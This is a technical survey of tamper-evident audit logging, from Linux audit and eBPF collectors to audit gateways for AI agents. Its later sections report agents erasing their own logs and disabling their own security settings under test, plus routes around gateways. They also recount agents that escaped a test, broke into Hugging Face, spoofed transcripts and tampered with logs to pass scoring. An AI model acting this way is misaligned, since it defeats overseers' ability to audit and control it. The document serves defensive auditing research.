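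Batching leaves more records in memory. If the agent keeps up, a machine with *N* cores holds up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records, or 2,000 on this machine. Giving equal weight to overhead and delay, Sekar and colleagues calculate the best value of *w* as √(*N* × *t*s/*t*q), which is between 6 and 7 here. They chose 8 because the result hardly changes between 5 and 10. eAudit also sends records of the most sensitive calls immediately.

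With these settings, eAudit lost no records in seven tests on up to 12 cores, even when programs made about 17 million system calls a second. Tracee and Tetragon lost about 90 per cent of the mail server's records, and Sysdig lost 60 per cent. The table gives each collector's processor time as a percentage of the time used by the program it was recording.

| Collector | Simulated mail server | Repeated program starts |
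|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% |
| Sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| Linux audit | 900% | 118% |

The figures for collectors that lost records are too low, because those collectors did only part of the work. The comparison also puts Tracee and Tetragon at a disadvantage. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that the tools' developers may never have intended them to log every system call, and Tetragon would produce far fewer events at a site that uses it to watch a few sensitive functions.

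eAudit's advantage comes mainly from the design of its records and buffers rather than from eBPF itself. Without batching, it lost more than half its records in many multicore tests. The slowest collector in the repeated-start test also used eBPF, and Sysdig ran as a kernel module because its eBPF version was slower. Sekar and colleagues suggest that other eBPF tools could adopt eAudit's techniques.

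### Measurements and designs since 2025

Heavy loss is still common in newer comparisons. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested their own eBPF logger, Nitro, against others in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. Nitro lost almost nothing, while the others lost between 31 and 98 per cent of records.

Several of NoDrop's developers have since tried moving audit work off the main processor. They presented their design, DPUaudit, at a computer-architecture conference in 2025, and *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) cites it. DPUaudit uses a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that usually sits on a network card. The design is "pull-based", meaning that the collector fetches the records instead of waiting for the monitored machine to send them. The developers aim for "near-zero cost" auditing, but a site would have to buy the extra hardware, whereas eAudit runs on a standard server.

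*WOOTdroid* (2026) brings eBPF tracing to Android, where older tools based on the kernel's ftrace facility silently overwrite old events when the reader falls behind. It treats lost events as an error in the audit record, not a performance problem, because an investigator missing the record of one network connection may be unable to trace a suspicious download to its source. Even modest losses can have this effect. If an investigator needs five records to connect an intruder's first action to the payroll file, and the collector loses 10 per cent of records at random, the chance of having all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and it falls to 1 per cent at the 60 per cent loss measured for Sysdig.

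Such measurements cover only part of the problem. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* notes that most provenance research assumes the collector records everything correctly. Among the systems it reviews, only eAudit had tested whether the collector stays available under load, and none had assessed the integrity or completeness of its records.

### Detection and evidence

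A detection tool can tolerate some loss. It may still raise an alert if it misses 20 of an intruder's 30 suspicious commands, and slowing the payroll service to record those 20 would harm the service's users. Missing records matter more in an audit trail, because investigators must be able to use it to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, including whether rlee never opened a file.

When the ring buffer is full, a collector can count the records it drops but cannot identify their source. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative method for captured network messages, marking each incomplete one to show that bytes are missing. This works only when part of the message reaches the collector.

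eBPF collectors are also easy for a privileged user to remove. Someone with root access can detach the program or kill the agent, and the kernel then normally discards the program. The audit daemon is no harder to kill, but the kernel's audit rules survive it, and the `auditctl -e 2` lock keeps them in place until a restart. An eBPF collector has no such lock unless its developers build one. It also starts only when the agent does, so it misses whatever ran earlier in start-up, while Linux audit can collect details from the beginning with `audit=1`.

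### Replacing Linux audit or running beside it

Sites that want to trace every flow of data have the strongest case for replacing Linux audit. At that level of detail, Linux audit slowed programs by a factor of five to eight, which few companies would accept. eAudit added an average of 5.8 per cent to the running time of the four tests not designed to stress system calls. A site can install eAudit on a standard kernel, but running a second collector uses processor time and adds another privileged program to the trusted computing base.

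Most sites, however, put much less load on Linux audit. Rules that cover logins, administrative commands and a few payroll files may produce several records a minute, and at that rate its slowness hardly matters. Linux audit also records information that an eBPF collector at the system-call boundary does not get automatically, such as messages from the login software and SELinux's reasons for refusing access. Heavy load is not always a reason to abandon it either. Bansal and colleagues modified Linux audit to replace each expected sequence of calls with a single record, which cut the log of an autopilot program by up to 93 per cent. The method requires a modified kernel and suits machines that repeat the same tasks.

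The Common Criteria specify which events to audit, which fields to record and what protections the records need, but they don't name a recording mechanism. A manufacturer could therefore include an eBPF collector in its security target and have it evaluated. The certification doesn't cover a collector that a site adds to a certified system, because the evaluators never examined it.

Configuration guides are less flexible. The Linux guides used by US government bodies and many companies include checks for particular `auditctl` rules, the lock on those rules and the daemon's response to a full disk. A server with only Falco or eAudit would fail these checks as written, however good its records were, unless the assessor accepted a documented exception.

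For most sites, eBPF complements kernel audit. Linux audit can keep a small set of records for accountability, with waiting enabled so that a short overload causes delay instead of loss, while an eBPF tool monitors the much larger stream of events for attacks. The administrator should keep the audit rules narrow, because the daemon has to keep up with the records they generate. If a rule covers every write on the machine, a single busy process can delay other processes.

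## Protecting records from a compromised system

Linux audit and eBPF collectors depend on the kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel controls both. The Orange Book's design has the same limit, because the trusted computing base (TCB) protects the audit trail only from those outside the TCB. An intruder who controls the TCB can delete or alter earlier records and decide what the system records from then on.

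Karger and Schell observed in their 1974 security evaluation of Multics that attackers could use software flaws to tamper with audit data, according to *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023). The Orange Book concentrated on holding registered users accountable and was aimed at systems where kernel flaws would be rare or absent. Few general-purpose kernels meet that condition; researchers have reported hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels in recent years.

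### Write-once storage and a second machine

In its 1987 guide, the National Computer Security Center suggested either recording the audit trail on a write-once device or forwarding it to a dedicated processor. With a write-once device, an intruder could add false messages but would find it hard to change an existing record. If the intruder stopped the audit software from writing, a long gap in the trail would be a warning. The device delayed review because someone first had to move the medium to a reader, so the Center suggested giving the administrator a copy of each record on its way to the device.

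*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) identifies other drawbacks of modern write-once drives. Someone has to replace the drive when it is full. A remote administrator can read it only through the computer's operating system, which may be compromised, and has no proof that the records came from the drive.

A separately administered log server avoids these problems, but neither remedy protects records still waiting in the machine's memory.

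### A key that changes after every record

Cryptography can make changes detectable even when the records stay on the compromised machine. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a record and a secret key. Without the key, an intruder cannot produce the right tag for an altered record. But an ordinary MAC is little help if the key stays in memory, because an intruder who takes over the kernel can read the key.

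Forward-secure logging solves this by replacing the key after each record:

1. The auditor chooses a key K₁, installs it on the payroll server and keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. The server computes the first record's tag as MAC(K₁, record 1).
3. It computes K₂ = H(K₁), where H is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.
4. It erases K₁ and uses K₂ for the next record.

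Suppose the administrator kmoss produces these three records and then takes over the kernel at 09:17.

| Record | Event | Tag | Key left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, kmoss logs in | MAC(K₁, record 1) | K₂ |
| 2 | 09:15, kmoss becomes root | MAC(K₂, record 2) | K₃ |
| 3 | 09:16, kmoss opens the March payroll file | MAC(K₃, record 3) | K₄ |

The attacker finds only K₄. He can use it to compute K₅ and all later keys, so he can forge records with valid tags from number 4 onwards. To alter record 3 he would need K₃, which he cannot work out from K₄. The auditor can start from K₁, recompute every key and tag, and see which records no longer match.

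SMF's signatures lack this property because its private key does not change with each record. But with forward-secure logging, anyone who holds K₁ can forge the whole trail, so the auditor must guard that key carefully, and a court or outside investigator has to trust the auditor.

### Deleting the end of the trail

If kmoss deletes record 3 together with its tag, records 1 and 2 still pass the check. Numbering the records would reveal deletions from the middle of the trail but not from the end, so the auditor needs independent evidence of how many records there should be.

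A counter can provide this if kmoss cannot turn it back, for example because a separate device keeps it. An outside checkpoint also works. If a log server stored a count of three records just after 09:16, a trail with only two is evidently incomplete. But if the last checkpoint was at 09:15, kmoss can delete record 3 without contradicting it. Frequent checkpoints therefore limit how much an intruder can remove unnoticed.

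### Shortening the exposed interval

A record is exposed from the time of the event until the system protects the record. Most systems, including eAudit, lengthen this interval by sending records in batches, which takes less time per record. On a USB 3.0 drive that Ahmad and colleagues tested, sending a single 512-byte block took 90 microseconds, but sending 2,000 blocks together took about 2 microseconds per block. The earlier example server, which produces 10,000 records a second, would spend 0.9 seconds of every second sending them individually.

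Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, addressed this with KennyLoggings, which computes each record's tag inside the kernel before the system call proceeds. If an intruder gains control through that call, the key for its record has already been erased. The intruder may still be able to delete the record from ordinary memory, but any change to its contents will be detectable.

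This protection slows the system. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) reports that KennyLoggings makes system calls take 40 to 53 per cent longer when many threads are busy. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and stores them in 3.2 MB of kernel memory. Hoang and colleagues recommend reducing this to a few hundred bytes, because a larger store of secrets is more exposed to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

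HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, instead moves the records to a separate audit device. The prototype cost $120 and connects by USB. The device adds each record at the next position in an index that can only increase. Only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete records or reset the index, so an intruder who controls the computer can do neither.

HardLog waits for the device only before 11 kinds of system call, which start or trace programs or change permissions. Before such a call, the kernel sends the new record and everything else in its buffer, then waits for the device to confirm receipt. For 33 other kinds, such as reading a file, the program continues at once and the record follows shortly afterwards. The longest delay is

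2*t*b + *c*,

where *t*b is the time needed to send a full buffer and *c* is a small constant for freeing other resources. The factor of two covers a record that arrives just after the kernel has started sending the previous batch. With a 1 MB buffer, *t*b was about 6 milliseconds and the longest delay was under 15. A write-once USB drive took 128 milliseconds to store the same amount.

HardLog slowed eight common programs by an average of 6.3 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for Linux audit, although the Redis database slowed by 48 per cent. HardLog prevents changes to stored records, so it does not need to check tags, which can cause false alarms. If a machine crashes before saving its latest records and tags, a later check may fail as though someone had tampered with the trail.

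Gandhi and colleagues consider 15 milliseconds too long on a modern computer. Their system, OmniLog, copies every record to protected memory before the system call runs. A layer with more control over the hardware than the operating system has, such as a hypervisor, protects this memory. The layer later saves the records to a drive that the operating system cannot reach. If the operating system tries to shut down or restart the machine, the layer saves the remaining records first.

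Copying to memory is much faster than sending data to a device. On an Intel machine, OmniLog took 5,324 processor cycles, or about a microsecond, to create and protect a record, while Linux audit took 8,001 cycles just to create one. With every system call recorded, OmniLog slowed ordinary programs by an average of 3.2 per cent on an Arm machine and 3.6 per cent on the Intel machine, compared with about 29 per cent for Linux audit on both. The SQLite database, which makes system calls unusually often, slowed much more. The prototypes had no way to retrieve the stored records.

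OmniLog still relies on a separate trusted computing base that runs beneath the operating system, much as Digital's VAX kernel did. Gandhi and colleagues assume that this layer has no significant flaws. They added fewer than 600 lines to the hypervisor, but the Intel prototype used KVM, a full-featured hypervisor with far more code. *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) presents a later design for Arm that protects the records by periodically changing memory permissions. According to Zhao and colleagues, this design needs much less trusted code and shortens the delay, but it slows programs that produce many records.

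### Nitro

Zhao and colleagues wanted tamper-evident records without special hardware or a recompiled kernel, so they built Nitro entirely in eBPF. Nitro keeps one combined tag T in memory, along with a key K and a secret state S. When a system call produces a record, Nitro does the following:

1. It updates the tag to T ⊕ MAC(K, record). The symbol ⊕ means comparing two binary numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.
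2. It uses the old state to compute a new state F(S, 0) and a new key F(S, 1), where F is a keyed one-way function. It then overwrites the old state and key.
3. Occasionally, it also computes a mask F(S, 2) from the old state and stores the combined tag in the log, encrypted with that mask.

This makes it harder to delete the end of the trail. To remove record 3, kmoss would need the combined tag as it stood after record 2. He could calculate it by taking out record 3's contribution, but Nitro has erased the key needed to do that. An old copy of the tag would also work, so Nitro encrypts the copies it stores. Zhao and colleagues point out that KennyLoggings stores its tags unencrypted, so an intruder can delete recent records and restore an earlier tag.

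The stored copies also help the auditor find where the trail was altered. The trail is unaltered up to the last copy that matches the auditor's calculation. QuickLog2, an earlier system, uses a single tag for a whole batch, so the auditor can tell only that something in the batch has changed.

Nitro is fast mostly because each processor core has its own tag, key and state, so cores can authenticate records in parallel. This takes only 48 bytes of secret data per core. Nitro also shortens records, to an average of 24 bytes in the mail-server test, and uses Chaskey, a MAC simple enough for the eBPF verifier to accept.

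Zhao and colleagues claim that Nitro improves performance by 10 to 25 times under stress and 2 to 10 times in realistic use. They measure the extra processor time that logging requires, and the main tamper-evident competitor in their tests is QuickLog2. If a job needs 100 seconds of processor time, and QuickLog2 adds 100 seconds while Nitro adds 10, the extra time falls tenfold but the total falls only from 200 seconds to 110.

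The gain depended on designing the logger and the cryptography together. When Zhao and colleagues added the same cryptography to eAudit, its overhead rose about 5.8 times and its losses about 35 times. In a test on the simulated mail server with 16 threads, using separate tags for each core accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in running time, and transferring data from the buffers less often accounted for most of the rest.

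Nitro still lost up to 2.2 per cent of its records in the stress tests. A record lost after Nitro has added it to the combined tag would presumably make the check fail, just as deletion by an intruder would. The auditor might then be unable to tell an overloaded machine from an attack.

Nitro also keeps records in memory longer than eAudit does. Zhao and colleagues argue that this does not reduce security, because an intruder with root access could change records on the machine's disk as easily as those in memory. The argument is weaker for a site that forwards its records. With Nitro's chosen settings, a record can stay in the kernel for about 1.2 seconds, and an intruder who takes over during that time can destroy it. The auditor would know that records were missing, but not what they contained. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their method with protected hardware such as HardLog's.

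The design also assumes that nobody can read Nitro's secrets before gaining root access, and that overwritten keys cannot be recovered. A major change to the kernel may require changes to Nitro's eBPF programs.

### Unchanged records and missing events

Like a valid SMF signature, a successful check proves only that a record has not changed since the system computed its tag, and only if the keys stayed secret until then. The check cannot reveal events that the system never recorded.

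The choice of audit rules can leave large gaps in the trail. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published programs that exploit kernel flaws and compared their system calls with seven common sets of audit rules. The best set covered an average of 15.4 per cent of an exploit's calls. The rules from a Common Criteria operating-system profile covered an average of 9.8 per cent, and for 77 of the programs they covered none. These averages may understate the rules' value, since one recorded call can be enough to start an investigation. But when the rules cover none of an exploit's calls, even a perfectly protected trail contains no record of the exploit.

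A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated records before computing their tags, which removed 88 per cent of records in the stress tests and about half in realistic ones. The remaining trail can pass every check, but discarding records, like other forms of log reduction, can lose details such as exact timing. Zhao and colleagues recommend ordinary Nitro for banks, governments and other users that need more complete records.

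After a takeover, the cryptography cannot show whether new records are true either. The HardLog paper disregards everything the computer records after an intruder takes control. To do the same, an investigator has to know when the takeover happened, and the tags do not reveal that. If kmoss uses K₄ to forge a record of himself logging out at 09:17, its tag will be as valid as a genuine record's.

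## Applying the precedent to AI agents

An intruder has to take over a machine before forging its records, but some AI agents can write to their own logs from the start. An agent combines a language model with a program called the runtime. The model receives a task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file, sending an email or running a shell command. It outputs the name of a tool and its arguments as text. The runtime calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next request.

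Developers usually keep the log in the runtime because every request passes through it. But the runtime is an ordinary program, and its tools often run under the same account, so its log has the same weakness as the payroll program's. An outsider may be able to exploit that weakness without breaking in, by using prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document change what the model requests.

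### Logs that an agent can erase

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls and the runtime to a kernel. The roles are similar, but an agent's runtime is often less protected than a kernel. A processor keeps user programs out of the kernel's memory, whereas in many agents the runtime, the tools and the code that handles files all have the same privileges.

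The team tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and accept third-party extensions. Most such agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In one test, the team sent each agent a secret in a chat message, which put the secret in the log, then told the agent to delete the log's contents. The deletion succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed on Nanobot, for which the team had turned on an optional sandbox.

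NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, which protects the host computer from the agent, but the log was presumably in the container too. When the team repeated the test on OpenClaw and IronClaw with GPT-5.5, a more capable model, both agents still deleted the log.

Pirch and colleagues used eBPF programs in the kernel to check whether their attacks had worked. They had to follow every process the agent started, and also the commands of Docker, a container service, because Docker starts processes outside the agent's process tree.

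### A tool gateway as the recorder

A tool gateway is a service that receives an agent's tool calls, checks and records them, and then calls the tools. It can meet the old audit requirement only if it satisfies four conditions.

Every action the agent takes must pass through the gateway. The simplest way to arrange this is to give only the gateway, not the agent, the passwords and network access that the tools need.

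The gateway must also run where the agent cannot alter it, for example under another account or on another machine. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a trusted computing base for agents that contains the code that checks tool calls and the audit subsystem, but not the model. The model's output is then only a proposal, which the trusted code can refuse. The design uses ordinary user-space services and needs no kernel changes.

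Each record must name the person the agent is acting for. If the administrator kmoss starts a task, the gateway should get his identity from his login, not from the model, and attach it to the task. Attribution becomes harder when one agent gives work to another. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) includes in the record the requesting agent, a link to that agent's own record of the request, and the authority it passed on. For requests between organizations, it recommends a signed token to prove that authority.

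Finally, someone other than the agent must control the audit trail and the switch that turns recording on or off. Pirch and colleagues told each of four agents to disable security measures by changing its own configuration, and two did. A gateway that reads its settings from a file the agent can edit would have the same fault. The person whose agent is under review should not control the trail either, for the reason Gligor gave for separating the auditor from the administrator.

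### A protected record of a claim

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which is designed to record what agents do on personal computers. PunkGo links its records with hashes so that later changes are detectable, but it shows why protecting the trail is not enough. It is a user-space program, although Zhang calls it a kernel and treats it as the TCB. In tests, it took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process each action.

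With PunkGo, the agent runs each command itself instead of having a gateway run it, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of this report but not whether it is true. If the agent doesn't submit a report, the trail has no record of the command. Zhang also excludes attackers with root access from the threat model, since they could rebuild the whole trail.

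PunkGo also doesn't record refused requests, whereas class C2 required systems to be able to record failures as well as successes. In a test of 20 requests, the five that exceeded the agent's permissions left no record. Zhang argues that each attempt uses up part of a limited budget, which discourages probing. But in the sequence Zhang describes, PunkGo rejects a forbidden request before it calculates how much of the budget to deduct.

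Bindschaedler and colleagues state a similar limit. Their recorder protects the events it receives, but they do not claim that every event reaches it.

### Routes around the gateway

An agent that can run shell commands may not need the gateway's other tools. It can read files with `cat` instead of the file-reading tool, and contact a website with a short script instead of the web tool. The gateway may record the command that started the script, but not what the script did.

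A gateway also misses calls to tools that bypass it. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents increasingly connect to tools directly. Many security designs, however, assume that agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface where one service can check every call. Pirch and colleagues also describe how an extension can replace a trusted tool with a different program of the same name, so an accurate record of the name would be misleading. Recording a hash of the program, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, would reveal the replacement.

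The operating system can close some of these routes. If it blocks all network connections from the agent's sandbox except those to the gateway, a script cannot contact a website directly. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, only NemoClaw, which filters network traffic, blocked a request to fetch an arbitrary web address. The gateway's complete mediation therefore depends on access controls in the kernel below it.

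That kernel is usually part of a general-purpose operating system. The Orange Book's evaluators examined the recorder together with everything it depended on, but no comparable evaluation supports these agent designs. A Common Criteria certificate for the operating system would not cover the gateway, just as it does not cover an added eBPF collector. Zhang gives arguments for PunkGo's main properties but no machine-checked proofs, and assumes that PunkGo's code is correct.

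### One call to run the tests

Suppose kmoss asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the payroll program. The agent changes the code and calls the gateway's `run_tests` tool. One test uses a third-party package, which opens the March payroll file and connects to an unfamiliar server. The table compares the two sets of records, using invented values.

| Subject | Gateway: one record | Kernel: several hundred records |
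|---|---|---|
| Person | kmoss | Account `agentsvc`, with no login identity |
| Task | Correct the rounding error | Nothing |
| Action | `run_tests` on the payroll program | 37 program starts |
| Files | Nothing | 640 opened, including `/srv/payroll/march` |
| Network | Nothing | One connection to 203.0.113.40, port 443 |
| Result | 212 tests passed | Success or failure of each system call |

The gateway's record is accurate, but it gives an auditor no reason to look further. The kernel's records show the suspicious connection but not why `agentsvc` was running these programs. They don't rule out that kmoss asked the agent to send the payroll file to an outside accountant. Neither trail shows whether any salary data left the machine, because the kernel recorded the server's address but not any data sent to it.

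An investigator can link the two trails if the gateway records the process number of the test program. The kernel records each process's parent, so the investigator can trace the connection back to the test. Without that number, the investigator has to match the trails by time. If `agentsvc` was working on 12 tasks at that moment, any of them could have made the connection.

If the package schedules a job for 03:00, even the process number won't link that job to the test program, because the system's scheduler, `cron`, will start it and it will not be a descendant of the test program.

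### Labels that follow a task

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented at a workshop that ended in October 2026, attaches labels in the kernel to connect such delayed actions to the agent's task. It works as follows:

1. eBPF programs read the agent's messages to the model just before encryption, and the replies just after decryption. The agent's own code does not have to change.
2. When AgentLoupe recognizes a new prompt, it gives the prompt a number and labels the thread that sent it.
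3. New processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label too, and passes it to any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections can carry labels in a similar way.
4. A user-space program groups the records by label, and a language model looks for signs of an attack.

In the payroll example, the scheduled job would receive the label when it ran the file the package had written. A new prompt gets a new number, linked to the earlier number if the agent has read a labelled file. This keeps separate tasks from merging.

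Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, an agent installed a `cron` job that later opened a connection to the attacker. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction to a file, and an agent in a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to the prompts that led to them. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight, an earlier tool that matches events by process tree, time and text, would have missed these connections, but they leave a direct comparison for future work.

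The table gives the average time for five runs of each task with the coding agent Claude Code.

| Task | Without AgentLoupe | With AgentLoupe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarizing a code repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s | 4.5% |
| Writing a small monitoring program | 100.4 s | 108.4 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 24.8 s | 7.7% |

This overhead is low enough for many sites, but two attacks provide little evidence of AgentLoupe's accuracy. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it labels an unrelated action or misses a related one. A gateway that serves many agents could be especially difficult because one process would handle requests with different labels, much like the payroll service that produces 500 payslips.

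A label identifies a prompt, not a person, so an investigator would still need the gateway's record to connect it to kmoss. The trail also contains the prompts, which may be confidential.

### The cost of checking each call

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report tests of their own tool, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It then stores the arguments, the decision and any output in a signed, hash-chained record.

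Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99 per cent of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice. The same check would be far too slow for system calls. Checking each of the 640 file opens in the payroll example would add more than five seconds to the tests.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the team selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of requests behind it, so when several agents work together, it may not identify the person who started the chain.

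### Dividing the work of logging

Usually, no single organization can produce the whole audit trail. The agent's developer has to build in a way to record inputs, tool calls and results, and a way for users to see what the agent did for them. The organization that deploys the agent should choose the settings, protect the trail and arrange for someone to respond to alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them is best placed to keep their records consistent.

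Developers also have to decide whether to record the model's reasoning, which may help explain why an agent chose one plan over another. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging it. They instead record the proposed action, which is enough to compare what the model requested with what the tool did. That comparison matters more for an audit trail than the model's account of its reasons.

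On a personal computer, the same person may install the agent, use it and keep its audit trail. Like a company with a single administrator, that person can separate these roles only by sending the trail to someone else.

### Whether monitoring or blocking is enough

Many companies already use observability tools, which collect an agent's prompts, tool calls and errors so that engineers can find faults. Adding a protected audit trail costs money and creates another store of sensitive data, but Nian and colleagues argue that observability tools often omit approvals or the caller's identity and seldom protect records from alteration. If a rule requires a person to approve any use of payroll data, and the records have no field for approval, nobody can tell from them whether the agent broke the rule.

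This reply is strongest where someone may later dispute what happened. For an agent that writes draft code in a disposable sandbox, with no network access or private data, ordinary monitoring is probably enough. Engineers also look at their monitoring tools every day, which is an advantage over the FBI's unread logs in the Hanssen case.

Nian and colleagues point out that even when a system blocks harmful calls, an investigator needs to know what it allowed and who overrode a refusal. Others would put the effort into blocking, since a record cannot undo a sent e-mail, and Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters. In their example, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and obtains a person's approval. If the trail contains only the final e-mail, it looks like a routine action. A gateway that blocks calls already has most of the facts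 needed for the record, so a site that uses one can add the audit trail with little extra work.

### Records of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs.

Outside investigators needed records from OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board OpenAI had not authorized, and 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.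 Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make the test's scoring program accept their cheating.

The transcripts were therefore useful but needed checking against records that the agents could not write. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access to its records, and OpenAI could redact their report before publication. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.
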